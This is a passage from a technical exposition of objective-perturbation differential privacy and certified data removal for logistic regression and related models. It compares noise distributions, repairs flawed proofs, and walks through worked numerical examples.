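Alternatively, b can be Gaussian, with independent coordinates that each have standard deviation σ. According to Redberg and colleagues, Kifer and colleagues analysed this version in 2012. It is now the usual choice. Dwork and colleagues use it, and Guo and colleagues use it in their algorithm but prove guarantees for both distributions. The expected squared length of b is dσ², so its typical length is σ√d. When d is large, the length varies little, with a standard deviation of about 0.7σ.

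The difference between d and √d matters with 784 weights. If the noise has to hide a fixed shift of length 2 at ε = 1, and we ignore the volume factor, the first distribution needs a = 0.5. The Gaussian, with δ = 0.0001, needs σ = 8.7 by the classical formula.

| | Density ∝ exp(−a‖b‖) | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| Typical length of b | 1,568 | 243 |
| Limit on the change in the weights, n = 10,001 | 15.7 | 2.4 |
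| Limit on the change in the weights, n = 1,000,001 | 0.157 | 0.024 |

With ten thousand points, noise from the first distribution could move the weights by more than 11.8, the maximum length of w*. The Gaussian limit of 2.4 equals the typical length of the noise that the Gaussian mechanism would add directly to the weights, because both calculations divide by the minimum curvature λn.

At these settings, the Gaussian typically gives shorter noise vectors once √d exceeds 4.34, or above about 19 weights, and its advantage grows in proportion to √d. With fewer weights, the first distribution typically gives shorter vectors, and it needs no δ.

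## The differential privacy guarantee of the linear term alone

The random linear term protects privacy even if the owner never runs a deletion update. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove this by comparing the density of the trained weights under two datasets that differ in one point. If one density is at most e^ε times the other at every weight vector, the same bound holds for the probability of any set of weight vectors, which is differential privacy with δ = 0. Their proof corrects an error in a 2008 proof by two of the same researchers. The 2012 version for Gaussian noise also had a gap, which went unnoticed for about ten years.

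### Two ratios

Let D and D′ each have n points and differ only in the last one, which is (x, y) in D and (x′, y′) in D′. Write the penalty as (k/2)‖w‖², where k = λn is its total strength and is the same for both datasets. By the density formula derived above, for any weight vector w,

f(w; D) / f(w; D′) = [p(b) / p(b′)] · [det H / det H′].

Here b and b′ are the noise vectors that lead to w under the two datasets, and H and H′ are the Hessians at w.

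The bound on the gradients limits the first ratio. When one point replaces another in logistic regression, b and b′ are at most 2 apart, so if the noise density is proportional to exp(−a‖b‖), this ratio is at most e^(2a).

The penalty controls the second ratio. Let β be an upper limit on the second derivative of the loss on one point, which is ¼ for logistic regression. Replacing the last point changes the Hessian by a matrix E = H′ − H, which subtracts a multiple of xxᵀ and adds a multiple of x′x′ᵀ. E has rank at most 2, so H⁻¹E has at most two non-zero eigenvalues, μ₁ and μ₂, and

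det H′ / det H = (1 + μ₁)(1 + μ₂).

The eigenvalues of E have absolute values that add up to at most 2β. Since H has a curvature of at least k in every direction, multiplying by H⁻¹ shrinks them by a factor of at least k, and the ratio of determinants is at most (1 + β/k)². The same argument works with D and D′ exchanged. Multiplying the two bounds gives differential privacy with

ε = 2a + 2 ln(1 + β/k).

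The number of weights d does not appear in this formula. It still affects accuracy, because the typical length of b is d/a.

### The algorithm and the share of ε for the determinants

The owner chooses ε first, so the algorithm works backwards from it:

1. Set aside 2 ln(1 + β/k) of ε for the determinants, and call the remainder ε′.
2. If ε′ is positive, keep the penalty. Otherwise, raise its total strength to β/(e^(ε/4) − 1) and set ε′ = ε/2.
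3. Draw b from the density proportional to exp(−ε′‖b‖/2).
4. Minimise the loss with the penalty from step 2 and the term bᵀw.

In the running example with n = 10,001, k is 100 and the determinants use 0.005 of the total ε = 1. With a million points, they use 0.00005. In both cases, almost all of ε remains for the noise.

Step 2 changes the penalty only when it is very weak. For logistic regression with ε = 1, it raises k to 0.88 if k is below about 0.39. At k = 0.88, the determinants account for exactly half of ε. Keeping the penalty unchanged is a poor choice when k is just above the threshold. At k = 0.4, this leaves only ε′ = 0.029, and with 784 weights the noise vector has a typical length of about 54,000. Raising k to 0.88 would reduce that length to about 3,100, so an owner in this position should strengthen the penalty even though the algorithm doesn't require it.

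The determinants matter more for losses with sharp bends. The support vector machine loss has a corner, which Chaudhuri and colleagues round off over an interval of width 2h. The second derivative of one such rounded loss reaches 1/(2h), so h = 0.01 gives β = 50. At k = 100, the determinants then use 0.81 of ε = 1.

Wang, Kifer and Lee (2018), in *Differentially Private Confidence Intervals for Empirical Risk Minimization*, halve the part of ε used by the determinant ratio. They compare H and H′ with A, the Hessian of the n − 1 shared points and the penalty, instead of with each other. Adding one point to A multiplies its determinant by a number between 1 and 1 + β/k, so the ratio of the determinants of H and H′ is at most 1 + β/k instead of its square. In the support vector machine example, this leaves 0.59 of ε for the noise instead of 0.19, so the noise can be about three times smaller.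 For logistic regression in the running example, the improvement is negligible. Watkins and Arora use the same comparison in their 2026 analysis.

### From swapping a point to removing one

These proofs swap one point for another, whereas a deletion guarantee has to compare datasets with and without a point. The argument becomes simpler in that case. The noise vectors differ by a single gradient of length at most 1, and the determinants differ by a factor of at most 1 + β/k, so

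ε = a + ln(1 + β/k).

For ε = 1 in the smaller running example, a can be 0.9975, which gives b a typical length of 786, half the length that the swap version needs.

The penalty's total strength k has to stay the same after the deletion. If it falls from λn to λ(n − 1), all d curvatures fall by λ, and the determinant can change by a further factor of up to (n/(n − 1))^d. In the running example, this factor is 1.08 with ten thousand points and 1.0008 with a million. The noise vector also shifts by an extra λw. The theorems in this section cover neither change, but an owner can avoid both by fixing k before training and comparing the model with one retrained at the same k.

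### The Gaussian version

Kifer, Smith and Thakurta extended the guarantee to Gaussian noise in 2012. Suppose that each point's gradient has length at most G and that its loss has a curvature of at most β in every direction. As Redberg and colleagues restate the theorem, the trained weights are (ε, δ)-differentially private if

k ≥ 2β/ε and σ ≥ G√(8 ln(2/δ) + 4ε) / ε.

Redberg and colleagues state this formula for adding or removing a point, the version needed for deletion. Cortild and Cartis give the same formula for replacing one point with another.

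Splitting ε in half explains the form of both conditions. Since ln(1 + β/k) is at most β/k, the first condition limits the determinant's share to ε/2. The second condition keeps the noise ratio within the other half. If the deleted point's gradient at w is g, the noise vector without the point is b′ = b + g, and for Gaussian noise

ln[p(b)/p(b′)] = bᵀg/σ² + ‖g‖²/(2σ²).

If g were a fixed vector, bᵀg would be Gaussian with standard deviation at most σG, and its absolute value would exceed σG√(2 ln(2/δ)) with probability at most δ. Requiring the right-hand side to stay below ε/2 except in that event gives a condition on σ that the theorem's formula satisfies.

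For the running example, G = 1 and β = ¼. The penalty needs a total strength of at least 0.5, and it has 100 or 10,000. The noise scale has to be at least

σ = √(8 × 9.90 + 4) ≈ 9.1.

The noise vector then has a typical length of 255, about a third of the length required with the other distribution. But almost half of ε goes unused in this example, because the theorem allots 0.5 to the determinant, which contributes at most 0.0025.

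### The noise and the minimiser depend on each other

The argument above treated g as fixed, but g is the gradient at the trained weights, which depend on b. The 2012 proof includes the claim that the difference between the two noise vectors is independent of the noise. Redberg and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that this claim is false in general, and they credit Agarwal and colleagues with finding the same error independently that year.

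The product bᵀg could be much larger if the direction of g depends on b. For a fixed g, it is typically about σG, because a random vector in many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any fixed direction. If the direction depends on b, the only general bound is G‖b‖, or about σG√d. With 784 weights, this bound is 28 times σG.

Generalised linear models escape the problem because each point's gradient can only point along its own x. The gradient is a number times x, and although that number depends on b, its absolute value is at most G if ‖x‖ = 1. Therefore

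|bᵀg| ≤ G |bᵀx|.

The owner fixes x before drawing b, so bᵀx is Gaussian. Redberg and colleagues use this inequality to repair the proof for logistic regression and other generalised linear models. The absolute value makes the bound slightly looser, because it treats positive and negative values of bᵀx as equally harmful.

The original proof of Chaudhuri and colleagues doesn't have this problem with the noise ratio, because the ratio is at most e^(2a) for any shift of length at most 2, even one that depends on b. The bound on the determinant ratio does rely on the structure of a generalised linear model, because otherwise one point can change the curvature in all d directions instead of one.

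For other smooth convex losses, Redberg and colleagues prove a weaker bound in which both parts grow with d. The determinant's part becomes −d ln(1 − β/k), which is 1.96 in the running example with ten thousand points and 0.02 with a million. The noise's part contains the term G‖b‖/σ², which is typically about 28/σ. Keeping that term below 1 requires σ above 28 instead of 9.1, which raises the typical length of b to at least 784 and removes the Gaussian's advantage over the other distribution.

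Logistic regression with K classes lies between these cases. Its loss depends on K inner products of weights with x, so each point's gradient can vary within K dimensions, and the same reasoning gives a factor of about √K instead of √d.

The general bound may be much too pessimistic. Suppose a point's loss is √(1 + ‖w‖²) and there is no other data. The gradient g then points along w, and w points directly away from the noise b, so g and b lie along the same line for every b. With 784 weights, k = 100 and σ = 9.1, the noise ratio alone makes a typical output about 17 times more likely without the point. But the determinant ratio makes it about 17 times more likely with the point, so the two almost cancel. A proof that bounds the two ratios separately cannot account for this cancellation.

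### How much noise is really necessary

Redberg and colleagues also tighten the guarantee for generalised linear models. They give the determinant only the share it needs, and they calculate the rest exactly instead of using a tail bound. Let

ε̃ = ε + ln(1 − β/k),

which is slightly less than ε. If k is greater than β and ε̃ is at least G²/(2σ²), the trained weights are (ε, δ)-differentially private with

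δ = 2[Φ(G/(2σ) − ε̃σ/G) − e^ε̃ · Φ(−G/(2σ) − ε̃σ/G)].

The expression in brackets is the exact δ of the Gaussian mechanism at ε̃, and the factor of 2 comes from the absolute value of bᵀx. The theorem's statement in the main text has ε where the first case should have ε̃, so implementations should follow the proof instead.

In the smaller running example, σ can fall from 9.1 to about 3.4. The linear-loss example above shows that a guarantee covering all generalised linear models needs σ to be at least about 3.2, so the remaining gap is about 5%.

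| Analysis, for removing one point at ε = 1 | δ | Noise scale σ | Typical length of b | Limit on the change in the weights, n = 10,001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaudhuri and colleagues, adapted to removal | 0 | – | 786 | 7.9 |
| Kifer and colleagues | 0.0001 | 9.1 | 255 | 2.6 |
| Redberg and colleagues | 0.0001 | 3.4 | 94 | 0.94 |
| Lower bound | 0.0001 | 3.2 | 89 | 0.89 |

With a million points, the values in the last column are a hundred times smaller. For an owner who already uses σ = 9.1, the improvement tightens the same model's guarantee from ε = 1 to about ε = 0.33. Under either guarantee, the owner can handle one deletion request without updating the model.

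### Stopping before the exact minimum

All of these proofs recover b from the published weights through the equation b = −∇L(w; D), which doesn't hold if the optimiser stops slightly short of the minimum. The exact stopping point can depend on the data in ways the proofs don't cover, and differential privacy must hold even against an observer who examines the last digits of the weights. *Privacy Loss of Noise Perturbation via Concentration Analysis of A Product Measure* (2025) calls the exact-minimum requirement impractical for large problems.

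In 2019, Iyengar and colleagues proposed a remedy called approximate minima perturbation. The owner runs any optimiser on L_b until the gradient's length is at most a small τ, then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ_out to each weight. Since L_b has a curvature of at least k, the stopping point is within τ/k of the exact minimum.

The original privacy proof for this method repeated the error about the dependence between b and the minimiser. Redberg and colleagues correct it by treating the published weights as a sum of two private outputs. The first is the exact minimiser, which the linear term protects. The second is the optimiser's error plus the output noise. Given the exact minimiser, the optimiser's errors under two datasets differ by at most 2τ/k, so the Gaussian mechanism can protect the second output.

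The extra noise can be tiny. With k = 100 and τ = 0.0001, the sensitivity of the second part is 0.000002. If the owner allocates ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001 to it, the classical formula gives a σ_out of about 0.0001, and the output noise has a typical length of 0.003 over 784 weights. At these settings, the linear term can move the weights by up to about 1. A smaller τ requires more computation, but for a strongly convex loss the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of 1/τ.

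The owner should check the gradient instead of running a fixed number of steps. The minimum can be anywhere, depending on the data and b, so in general a fixed number of steps does not guarantee that the optimiser has come close enough to it.

Redberg and colleagues also extend the method to losses with unbounded gradients, such as squared error, by shortening each point's gradient to a chosen limit if it is longer. For a convex generalised linear model, the shortened gradients still belong to a convex loss with the same curvature limit β, so the guarantee holds with G equal to the chosen limit. Without a limit on the gradients, the owner has to restrict the allowed weights, and the noise must grow with the size of the allowed region. In Cortild and Cartis's experiments on least-squares regression, the error of the linear method rose as the region grew, while the error of their random quadratic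 term stayed stable.

The guarantee that Watkins and Arora prove for unfinished gradient descent needs no output noise. Their logistic regression example has a million points, 10,000 weights and λ = 0.01. With a noise scale equivalent to σ = 10 here, 1,319 steps are enough for ε = 1 and δ = 0.0000001 when one point is swapped for another. A more detailed calculation reduces this to 519 steps. As the number of steps grows, their bound on δ approaches a limit slightly looser than Redberg and colleagues' bound for the same shift in b. The improvement is therefore that they can certify an unfinished optimisation, not that they need less noise.

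This guarantee covers only one particular optimiser, whereas approximate minima perturbation allows any. It also depends on the starting point. Watkins and Arora start at zero, though their proof allows any fixed public starting point. They also give an example with a linear loss in which the owner starts at a positive multiple of b. With a certain step size, the noise from the starting point exactly cancels the noise from the linear term, so the published weights are deterministic.

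### Comparison with private gradient descent

The usual way to train a model with differential privacy is private stochastic gradient descent, a form of gradient perturbation that also limits each point's gradient to a fixed maximum length. Unlike the linear term, it works for neural networks. For linear models, Redberg and colleagues argue that it needs on the order of n² gradient evaluations to reach the best possible error, while approximate minima perturbation with a suitable optimiser needs on the order of n log n. They also argue that trying several values of its settings, such as the learning rate, on private data uses up some of ε.

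With approximate minima perturbation, the owner can try different learning rates without weakening the guarantee, because the guarantee holds at any point where the gradient is small enough. The owner does not have the same freedom with settings that affect the guarantee. Redberg and colleagues chose k and σ by a fixed rule that did not use the data, keeping σ within 1.3 times the noise of the Gaussian mechanism.

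They compared the methods on binary classification with δ = 0.00001 and averaged the results over ten runs. Adult is a set of census records in which the task is to predict whether a person's income exceeds $50,000. Synthetic-L is an artificial dataset with few features. They ran private gradient descent both with and without counting the privacy loss from choosing among learning rates. The table gives accuracy on test data.

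| Dataset | ε | Gradient descent, tuning cost ignored | Approximate minima perturbation | Gradient descent, tuning cost included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.1 | 81.61% | 81.37% | 78.32% |
| Adult | 1 | 83.54% | 83.18% | 82.40% |
| Adult | 8 | 84.19% | 83.99% | 83.66% |
| Synthetic-L | 0.1 | 93.85% | 90.05% | 77.34% |
| Synthetic-L | 1 | 95.25% | 94.50% | 93.15% |
| Synthetic-L | 8 | 95.43% | 95.30% | 95.17% |

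The linear term does better than gradient descent in every row when tuning the learning rate uses part of gradient descent's privacy budget, and worse in every row when it doesn't. The comparison therefore depends on whether the owner already knows a good learning rate, perhaps from public data. The linear term's advantage is large only at ε = 0.1, where tuning uses much of the small budget. At ε = 8, the three methods are within 0.6 percentage points of one another on both datasets.

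The privacy accounting may also put gradient descent at a disadvantage. Redberg and colleagues used Rényi differential privacy, which bounds an exponential average of the privacy loss, because the best available results on the privacy loss from tuning use that measure. Tighter numerical methods exist for gradient descent, but Redberg and colleagues could not combine these methods with equally good bounds on tuning. On the other hand, they tuned only the learning rate. Also tuning the batch size and the number of passes over the data would probably have increased the privacy loss from tuning gradient descent.

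## Deleting a point: the Newton step, the leftover gradient and the certificate

The linear term alone can hide one deletion if its noise is large enough to mask the deleted point's whole influence on the weights. Guo and colleagues first update the weights to remove most of that influence, so the noise only has to mask what remains. With enough data, very little remains, and the owner can train with far less noise.

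### The Newton update

Let w* be the trained weights, which minimise L_b(w; D), and let R be the retained data. Deleting the point (x, y) takes two terms out of the loss: the point's error and its share of the penalty, (λ/2)‖w‖². The gradient of the full loss is zero at w*, so the gradient of the retained-data loss L_b(w; R) at w* is −Δ, where

Δ = ∇ℓ(w*ᵀx, y) + λw*.

Retraining would find the weights at which the retained-data gradient is zero. The Newton step estimates them by treating the loss as quadratic near w*. Let H = ∇²L(w*; R) be the Hessian of the retained-data loss. Moving the weights by a small vector v changes the gradient by about Hv, and −Δ + Hv = 0 when v = H⁻¹Δ. The updated weights are therefore

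w⁻ = w* + H⁻¹Δ.

Statisticians call this step, H⁻¹Δ, the influence function of the point. It is longest for unusual points. Among the handwritten threes and eights in Guo and colleagues' training data, the digits with the longest steps were oddly shaped and those with the shortest were typical.

Forming the Hessian takes on the order of d²n operations, and inverting it takes d³. With 784 weights and ten thousand points, that is about 6 billion and 0.5 billion. The owner can form the Hessian before any request arrives, so only the inversion has to wait. The formula for w⁻ doesn't contain b, so the owner does not have to store the noise vector. (Anyone who has w* and all of D can recompute b from the equation b = −∇L(w*; D), which is one more reason to erase the deleted record itself.)

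The earlier example with one weight and 100 people shows how accurate the step can be. With b = 0, the trained weight is 0.8091. To delete a person with the label −1, the owner computes Δ = 0.700 and H = 22.09. The step is 0.0317 and the updated weight is 0.8407. Retraining would give 0.8409, so the update covers more than 99% of the distance from the original weight to the retrained one.

### A bound on the gradient residual

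To judge the update without retraining, the owner can look at the gradient residual

u = ∇L_b(w⁻; R),

which is zero only if w⁻ is exactly the retrained minimum for the same b. Guo and colleagues bound its length in four steps:

1. The gradient at w* is −Δ, and moving to w⁻ changes it by H̄H⁻¹Δ, where H̄ is the average Hessian along the line from w* to w⁻. Therefore u = (H̄ − H)H⁻¹Δ.
2. Suppose the second derivative of the loss on one point changes by at most γ when wᵀx changes by 1, and every ‖x_i‖ is at most 1. The Hessian then changes by at most γ(n − 1)‖H⁻¹Δ‖ along the line, so ‖u‖ ≤ γ(n − 1)‖H⁻¹Δ‖².
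3. If each point's gradient has length at most C, so has λw*, and ‖Δ‖ ≤ 2C.
4. The retained-data loss has a curvature of at least λ(n − 1), so ‖H⁻¹Δ‖ ≤ 2C/(λ(n − 1)).

Together these give

‖u‖ ≤ 4γC²/(λ²(n − 1)).

The bound shrinks as n grows because the point's influence on the weights falls as 1/n, and the error of a quadratic approximation is proportional to the square of the step. The error per point is therefore of order 1/n², and the sum over n points is of order 1/n.

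For logistic regression, C = 1, and Guo and colleagues use γ = ¼. In the running example with λ = 0.01, the bound, which we call ε′, is 1 for n = 10,001 and 0.01 for n = 1,000,001.

The printed proof evaluates the Hessian at a single point on the line but, as noted earlier, a suitable point may not exist. Averaging the Hessian along the line avoids this problem and also improves the bound. The Hessian's change grows from zero at w* to its full size at w⁻, so its average change is at most half the maximum. Heinzler and colleagues' bound includes this factor of ½. The value ¼ for γ is also larger than necessary, because the second derivative s(1 − s) never changes faster than 1/(6√3), or about 0.096, the constant Watkins and Arora use. With both improvements, ε′ falls to 0.19 and 0.0019.

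Real residuals can be even smaller. In the one-weight example, u is −0.0041, while the printed bound for n = 100 is 101, mainly because the bound uses the curvature of 0.99 guaranteed by the penalty, while the data raise the actual curvature to 22. Guo and colleagues therefore also give a bound that the owner computes from the actual data. This bound matters most when deletions accumulate.

### Why least squares leaves nothing behind

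With squared error, the second derivative of the loss is the same at every w, so the Hessian is constant and H̄ equals H. The quadratic approximation behind the Newton step is therefore exact, and u is zero.

In the earlier regression on 784 basis vectors, for example, training sets the fifth weight to 1.016. After the owner deletes the fifth point, Δ is −7.957 in that coordinate and the curvature is 7.83, so the step is −1.016 and the weight becomes exactly zero, as it would after retraining. The certificate holds with ε = 0 and δ = 0, and the owner doesn't need the linear term.

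### How the noise hides the residual

For other losses the residual has to be hidden, and a short bound on it isn't enough, because its direction can still point to the deleted data. The masking argument starts from the definition of u. At the updated weights,

∇L(w⁻; R) + b = u, or ∇L(w⁻; R) + (b − u) = 0.

The updated weights therefore exactly minimise the retained-data loss with the noise vector b − u in place of b. Retraining would minimise the same loss with a fresh noise vector drawn from the density p. Noise vectors and weight vectors correspond one to one, so telling an updated model from a retrained one is exactly as hard as telling b − u from b.

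This comparison is simpler than the one for differential privacy because both models minimise a loss on R and share the same map from noise to weights. In differential privacy, the two models come from different datasets, so their Hessians differ and a ratio of determinants appears.

If u were a fixed vector of length at most ε′, b − u would be a Gaussian vector with its centre shifted by at most ε′. This is the Gaussian mechanism with sensitivity ε′, so the noise scale has to be

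σ = cε′/ε, with c = √(2 ln(1.5/δ)).

(The classical formula uses 1.25 instead of Guo and colleagues' 1.5, which changes σ by about 1%.) An owner who has already chosen σ can hide a residual of length up to σε/c. This limit is the removal budget. At δ = 0.0001, c is 4.39, which gives the following values for ε = 1.

| | n = 10,001 | n = 1,000,001 |
|---|---|---|
| Bound on the gradient residual, ε′ | 1 | 0.01 |
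| Noise scale σ | 4.4 | 0.044 |
| Typical length of b over 784 weights | 123 | 1.2 |
| Limit on the change in the weights | 1.2 | 0.00012 |

Guo and colleagues also allow noise with a density proportional to exp(−(ε/ε′)‖b‖), which needs no δ. This noise has a typical length of 784 in the smaller example and 7.8 in the larger one, about six times as long as the Gaussian noise.

If the owner leaves the weights alone, one deletion requires σ = 3.4 under the tightest differential privacy analysis, which keeps the total strength of the penalty fixed. If the owner also keeps it fixed when using the update, Δ is just the point's own gradient, whose length is at most 1 instead of 2. The bound ε′ then falls by a factor of four, and σ is about 1.1 with ten thousand points and 0.011 with a million. The update therefore cuts the noise by factors of about 3 and 300, respectively. This factor is proportional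 to λ²n. At λ = 0.01 with fewer than about 2,500 points, the worst-case bound on the residual exceeds the length of the gradient the update is meant to remove, so the owner has no reason under this certificate to run the update.

### The residual depends on the noise

The masking argument treated u as a fixed vector, but u depends on b. The noise vector determines w*, and w* determines Δ, H and the residual. Guo and colleagues do require the bound ε′ to be independent of b. However, their proof needs more than that. It computes the density of b − u at a point z as

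∫ g(v) p(z + v) dv,

where g is the density of u. This formula is correct if u and b are independent. Otherwise, p(z + v) has to be replaced by the density of b given that u = v, which can be very different from p. The oversight is similar to the one that Redberg and colleagues found in proofs about differential privacy.

A bound on the residual's length isn't enough. Suppose a solver rounds each coordinate of b to the nearest multiple of h, then exactly minimises the retained-data loss with the rounded vector. Its residual is the rounding error, which is at most h/2 in each coordinate and so at most h√d/2 in length. With 784 weights and h = 0.071, the residual's length is at most 1 for every b, so the solver meets the stated conditions of the masking theorem with ε′ = 1.

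But its possible outputs form a discrete set, with one weight vector for each grid point. Retraining with unrounded noise produces one of these vectors with probability zero. An observer who computes ∇L(w; R) at the published weights and finds only multiples of 0.071 therefore knows that the model came from the solver, so no guarantee with δ below 1 can hold.

The theorem is about densities and this output has none, but the guarantee can also fail when the output has one. Suppose the solver moves b only 99% of the way to the nearest grid point. The output then has a density, and the residual is still at most 1. But the noise vectors the solver uses lie in tiny cubes that fill a fraction 1/100⁷⁸⁴ of the space, and retraining almost never uses a noise vector from one of these cubes.

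Watkins and Arora published a related example in which the starting point cancels the noise. The residual in their example is as long as the noise, so a limit on the residual's length would rule out the example. The rounding solver shows that even a small residual can invalidate the guarantee if it depends on b in the wrong way.

### The missing determinant

The Newton step is smooth, unlike rounding, so the correct density of b − u follows from a change of variables. Write z = b − u and let J = ∂u/∂b be the matrix of derivatives of the residual with respect to the noise. If the map from b to z is one-to-one, the density of z is

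q(z) = p(b) / |det(I − J)|.

The masking proof compares p(b) with p(z) but omits the factor |det(I − J)|, which measures how much the update compresses or stretches the noise. The rounding solver compresses the noise to points, so the determinant is zero.

For the Newton step, the factor follows from three maps: from b to the trained weights w*, from w* to the updated weights w⁻, and from w⁻ to z = −∇L(w⁻; R). Let K be the Hessian of the full-data loss at w*, let H⁺ be the Hessian of the retained-data loss at w⁻, and let T be the rate at which H changes in the direction of the step, multiplied by the length of the step. The derivatives of the three maps are −K⁻¹, H⁻¹(K − T) and −H⁺. Multiplying their determinants gives

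det(I − J) = (det H⁺ / det H) · (det(K − T) / det K).

In the one-weight example at b = 0, these quantities are H = 22.09, H⁺ = 21.83, K = 22.32 and T = −0.26. The first ratio is 0.9883 and the second is 1.0115, so the factor is 0.9996. Leaving out this factor changes the density by 0.04%. The ratios nearly cancel because H⁺ is close to H + T.

With many weights, the factor is a product over d directions. If each of 784 directions contributed 0.9996, the product would be 0.74, which uses up 0.30 of ε. For a general smooth loss, nothing obvious prevents the amount of ε used from growing with d in this way.

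In a generalised linear model, the total curvature of the data limits the product. T and H⁺ − H are both sums over the retained points, and each point contributes a multiple of x_i x_iᵀ. Since ‖x_i‖ is at most 1, that matrix has a total curvature of at most 1 over all directions together. The change summed over all 784 directions therefore obeys the same limit, γ(n − 1)‖H⁻¹Δ‖, as the change in any single direction. Dividing by the minimum curvature λ(n − 1) gives

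τ = γ‖Δ‖/(λ²(n − 1)),

and the logarithm of the missing factor is at most 2 ln(1/(1 − τ)) in absolute value. With γ = 0.096 and ‖Δ‖ = 2, this is 0.43 for ten thousand points and 0.004 for a million, however many weights the model has. Watkins and Arora use the same property of generalised linear models to control a determinant in their differential privacy proof.

These limits ignore the near-cancellation between the two ratios. Taking it into account reduces them to less than 0.05 and about 0.000004.

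### Repairing the Gaussian argument

The dependence between u and b also affects the ratio of the noise densities. For Gaussian noise,

ln[p(b)/p(b − u)] = −bᵀu/σ² + ‖u‖²/(2σ²).

If u is fixed, bᵀu is Gaussian with a standard deviation of at most σε′. If u can point in any direction relative to b, the only limit is ε′‖b‖. In the smaller example this makes the first term as large as 6.4, when the whole of ε is 1. (As in the differential privacy proofs, the other noise distribution doesn't have this problem, so it only needs the determinant.)

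The repair that Redberg and colleagues found for differential privacy used the fact that a single point's gradient always lies along its own x. The residual is a sum over all the retained points, but a similar argument works. By step 1 of the residual bound, u is a weighted sum of the vectors x_i, and the weight on each one is at most ½γ‖H⁻¹Δ‖² in absolute value. Adding up the n − 1 terms gives

|bᵀu| ≤ ε′ · (average of |bᵀx_i| over the retained points),

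where ε′ is the residual bound with the factor of ½. The owner fixes the data before drawing b, so each bᵀx_i is Gaussian with a standard deviation of at most σ, and its absolute value has a mean of at most 0.8σ. The average can't change by more than the length of the change in b. By a standard concentration inequality for Gaussian vectors, it exceeds

σ(0.8 + √(2 ln(1/δ)))

with probability at most δ. At δ = 0.0001 this is 5.1σ. The residual can depend on b in any way that respects the limit on the weights, and the bound still holds.

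The same reasoning works in the other direction, starting from a retrained model. Combining it with the determinant gives a certificate for logistic regression with

ε = 5.1ε′/σ + ε′²/(2σ²) + 2 ln(1/(1 − τ)).

At the noise scales in the table above, 4.4 and 0.044, this formula gives ε of about 0.66 and 0.23. Both are below the promised ε = 1, so the published calibration is safe in the running example despite the gap in the proof. It is safe because ε′ = 1 and ε′ = 0.01 overstate the residual by a factor of about five, and the excess is enough to cover the effects of the dependence and the determinant. With the repaired argument, σ can fall to about 1.8 and 0.010 for ε = 1.

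The conclusion does not automatically extend to other losses or to a tighter residual bound. A much smaller bound calculated from the data lacks the excess in the worst-case ε′ that covers the gap. It also depends on w*, and hence on b, so this proof doesn't cover it as it stands.

### The noise also lengthens Δ

The printed bound ‖Δ‖ ≤ 2C has a smaller error. Its proof sets the gradient of L to zero at w*, but the trained weights minimise L_b. Including b, as in the earlier calculation of how far one point shifts the noise vector, raises the bound to ‖Δ‖ ≤ 2C + ‖b‖/n. In the one-weight example, Δ is exactly 0.7 − b/100.

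The effect on the numbers is small. In the smaller running example, ‖b‖/n is typically 0.012, which raises the residual bound by 1.2%. With a million points, the increase is about one part in a million. The values of 0.66 and 0.23 above include this correction.

In principle, however, b can be arbitrarily long, so the bound on the residual is no longer a constant. The owner can choose a length that b almost never exceeds, use it in the bound, and add the small probability of a longer b to δ. In the smaller example, ‖b‖ ≤ 200 is a very safe choice and gives ‖Δ‖ ≤ 2.02. Keeping the penalty's total strength fixed after a deletion is simpler, because ‖Δ‖ is then at most C for every b.

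### Published methods that avoid the dependence

Approximate minima perturbation adds independent noise to the finished weights. Iyengar and colleagues introduced it for optimisers that stop early, and Redberg and colleagues later corrected its privacy proof. The same idea works here. For the same b, the updated and retrained weights are at most ε′/(λ(n − 1)) apart. If the owner adds Gaussian noise to the weights after every training run and every update, the noise can hide this difference separately for each value of b, so it no longer matters how u depends on b. In the smaller example, with the printed ε′ = 1, a standard deviation of about 0.043 per weight is enough.

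With this repair, deletion no longer needs the linear term, because the added noise provides the whole certificate. Much of the later theory also relies on added noise. Sekhari and colleagues add it to the weights after a Newton step, and Heinzler and colleagues analyse the same algorithm.

Zou, Auddy and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings*, also add noise to the weights, but they study models in which the number of weights grows in proportion to the number of data points. They use bounds that hold for most random datasets, because worst-case bounds on quantities such as the gradient residual can be extremely large or even infinite in this setting. They conclude that one Newton step is unreliable here, even for deleting a single point, because the noise needed to hide the step's error spoils the predictions. Two steps are enough when the number of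 deletions stays bounded.

*Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) replaces Zou's definition of certified removal with one based on Gaussian noise and proves that a single noisy Newton step is then both private and accurate, without a second step. Zou and colleagues use noise with a density proportional to exp(−a‖b‖), which typically gives much longer vectors than Gaussian noise when there are many weights. The Newton step is the same in both papers, so the disagreement about a second step is mostly about the kind of guarantee and the noise that goes with it. These results are more relevant to the smaller running example, which has about 13 data points per weight, than to the larger one, which has about 1,300.

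### What else the certificate assumes

Training has to reach the exact minimum. Suppose it stops at a point where the full-data gradient is r instead of zero. The Newton update assumes that this gradient is zero, so it passes r on unchanged:

u = r + (H̄ − H)H⁻¹Δ.

Guo and colleagues mention in a footnote that approximate training adds a small error term. Its relative size depends on the number of data points: a leftover gradient of length 0.01 adds 1% to the residual bound with ten thousand points, but doubles the bound with a million. Benarroch and colleagues warn that this optimisation error carries over into Newton certificates, which may become vacuous far from convergence. The error also carries over for least squares, where the residual is then r instead of zero.

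An owner who keeps b can reduce the problem by computing the retained-data gradient directly and using it in place of −Δ in the Newton step. The step then corrects for r as well, and for least squares it reaches the exact minimum from any starting point. The problem remains for the retrained model, whose optimiser also stops early. The error r can also depend on b, so, as in the rounding example, a small r is not enough without an argument about how the optimiser responds to the noise.

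Computers also introduce rounding errors. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning*, note that finite-precision arithmetic is known to break guarantees proved for exact arithmetic, including those of differential privacy. They built a check that computes a rigorous upper bound on a method's certificate quantity for the weights stored in memory. When they applied it to the Newton update, the point at which the owner has to retrain shifted by 0 to 4 deletion requests, so rounding errors had only a small effect on the size of the residual in these tests. The check does not show that the stored weights have the right distribution, which is the part of the guarantee that the rounding solver breaks.

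The worst-case bound also requires every point's gradient to have bounded norm and every second derivative to be Lipschitz. Logistic regression meets both conditions once the owner scales the data so that ‖x_i‖ ≤ 1. A loss with an unbounded gradient has no finite C, so the bound gives no value for ε′. Least squares is an exception because its Newton step is exact and leaves no residual to bound.

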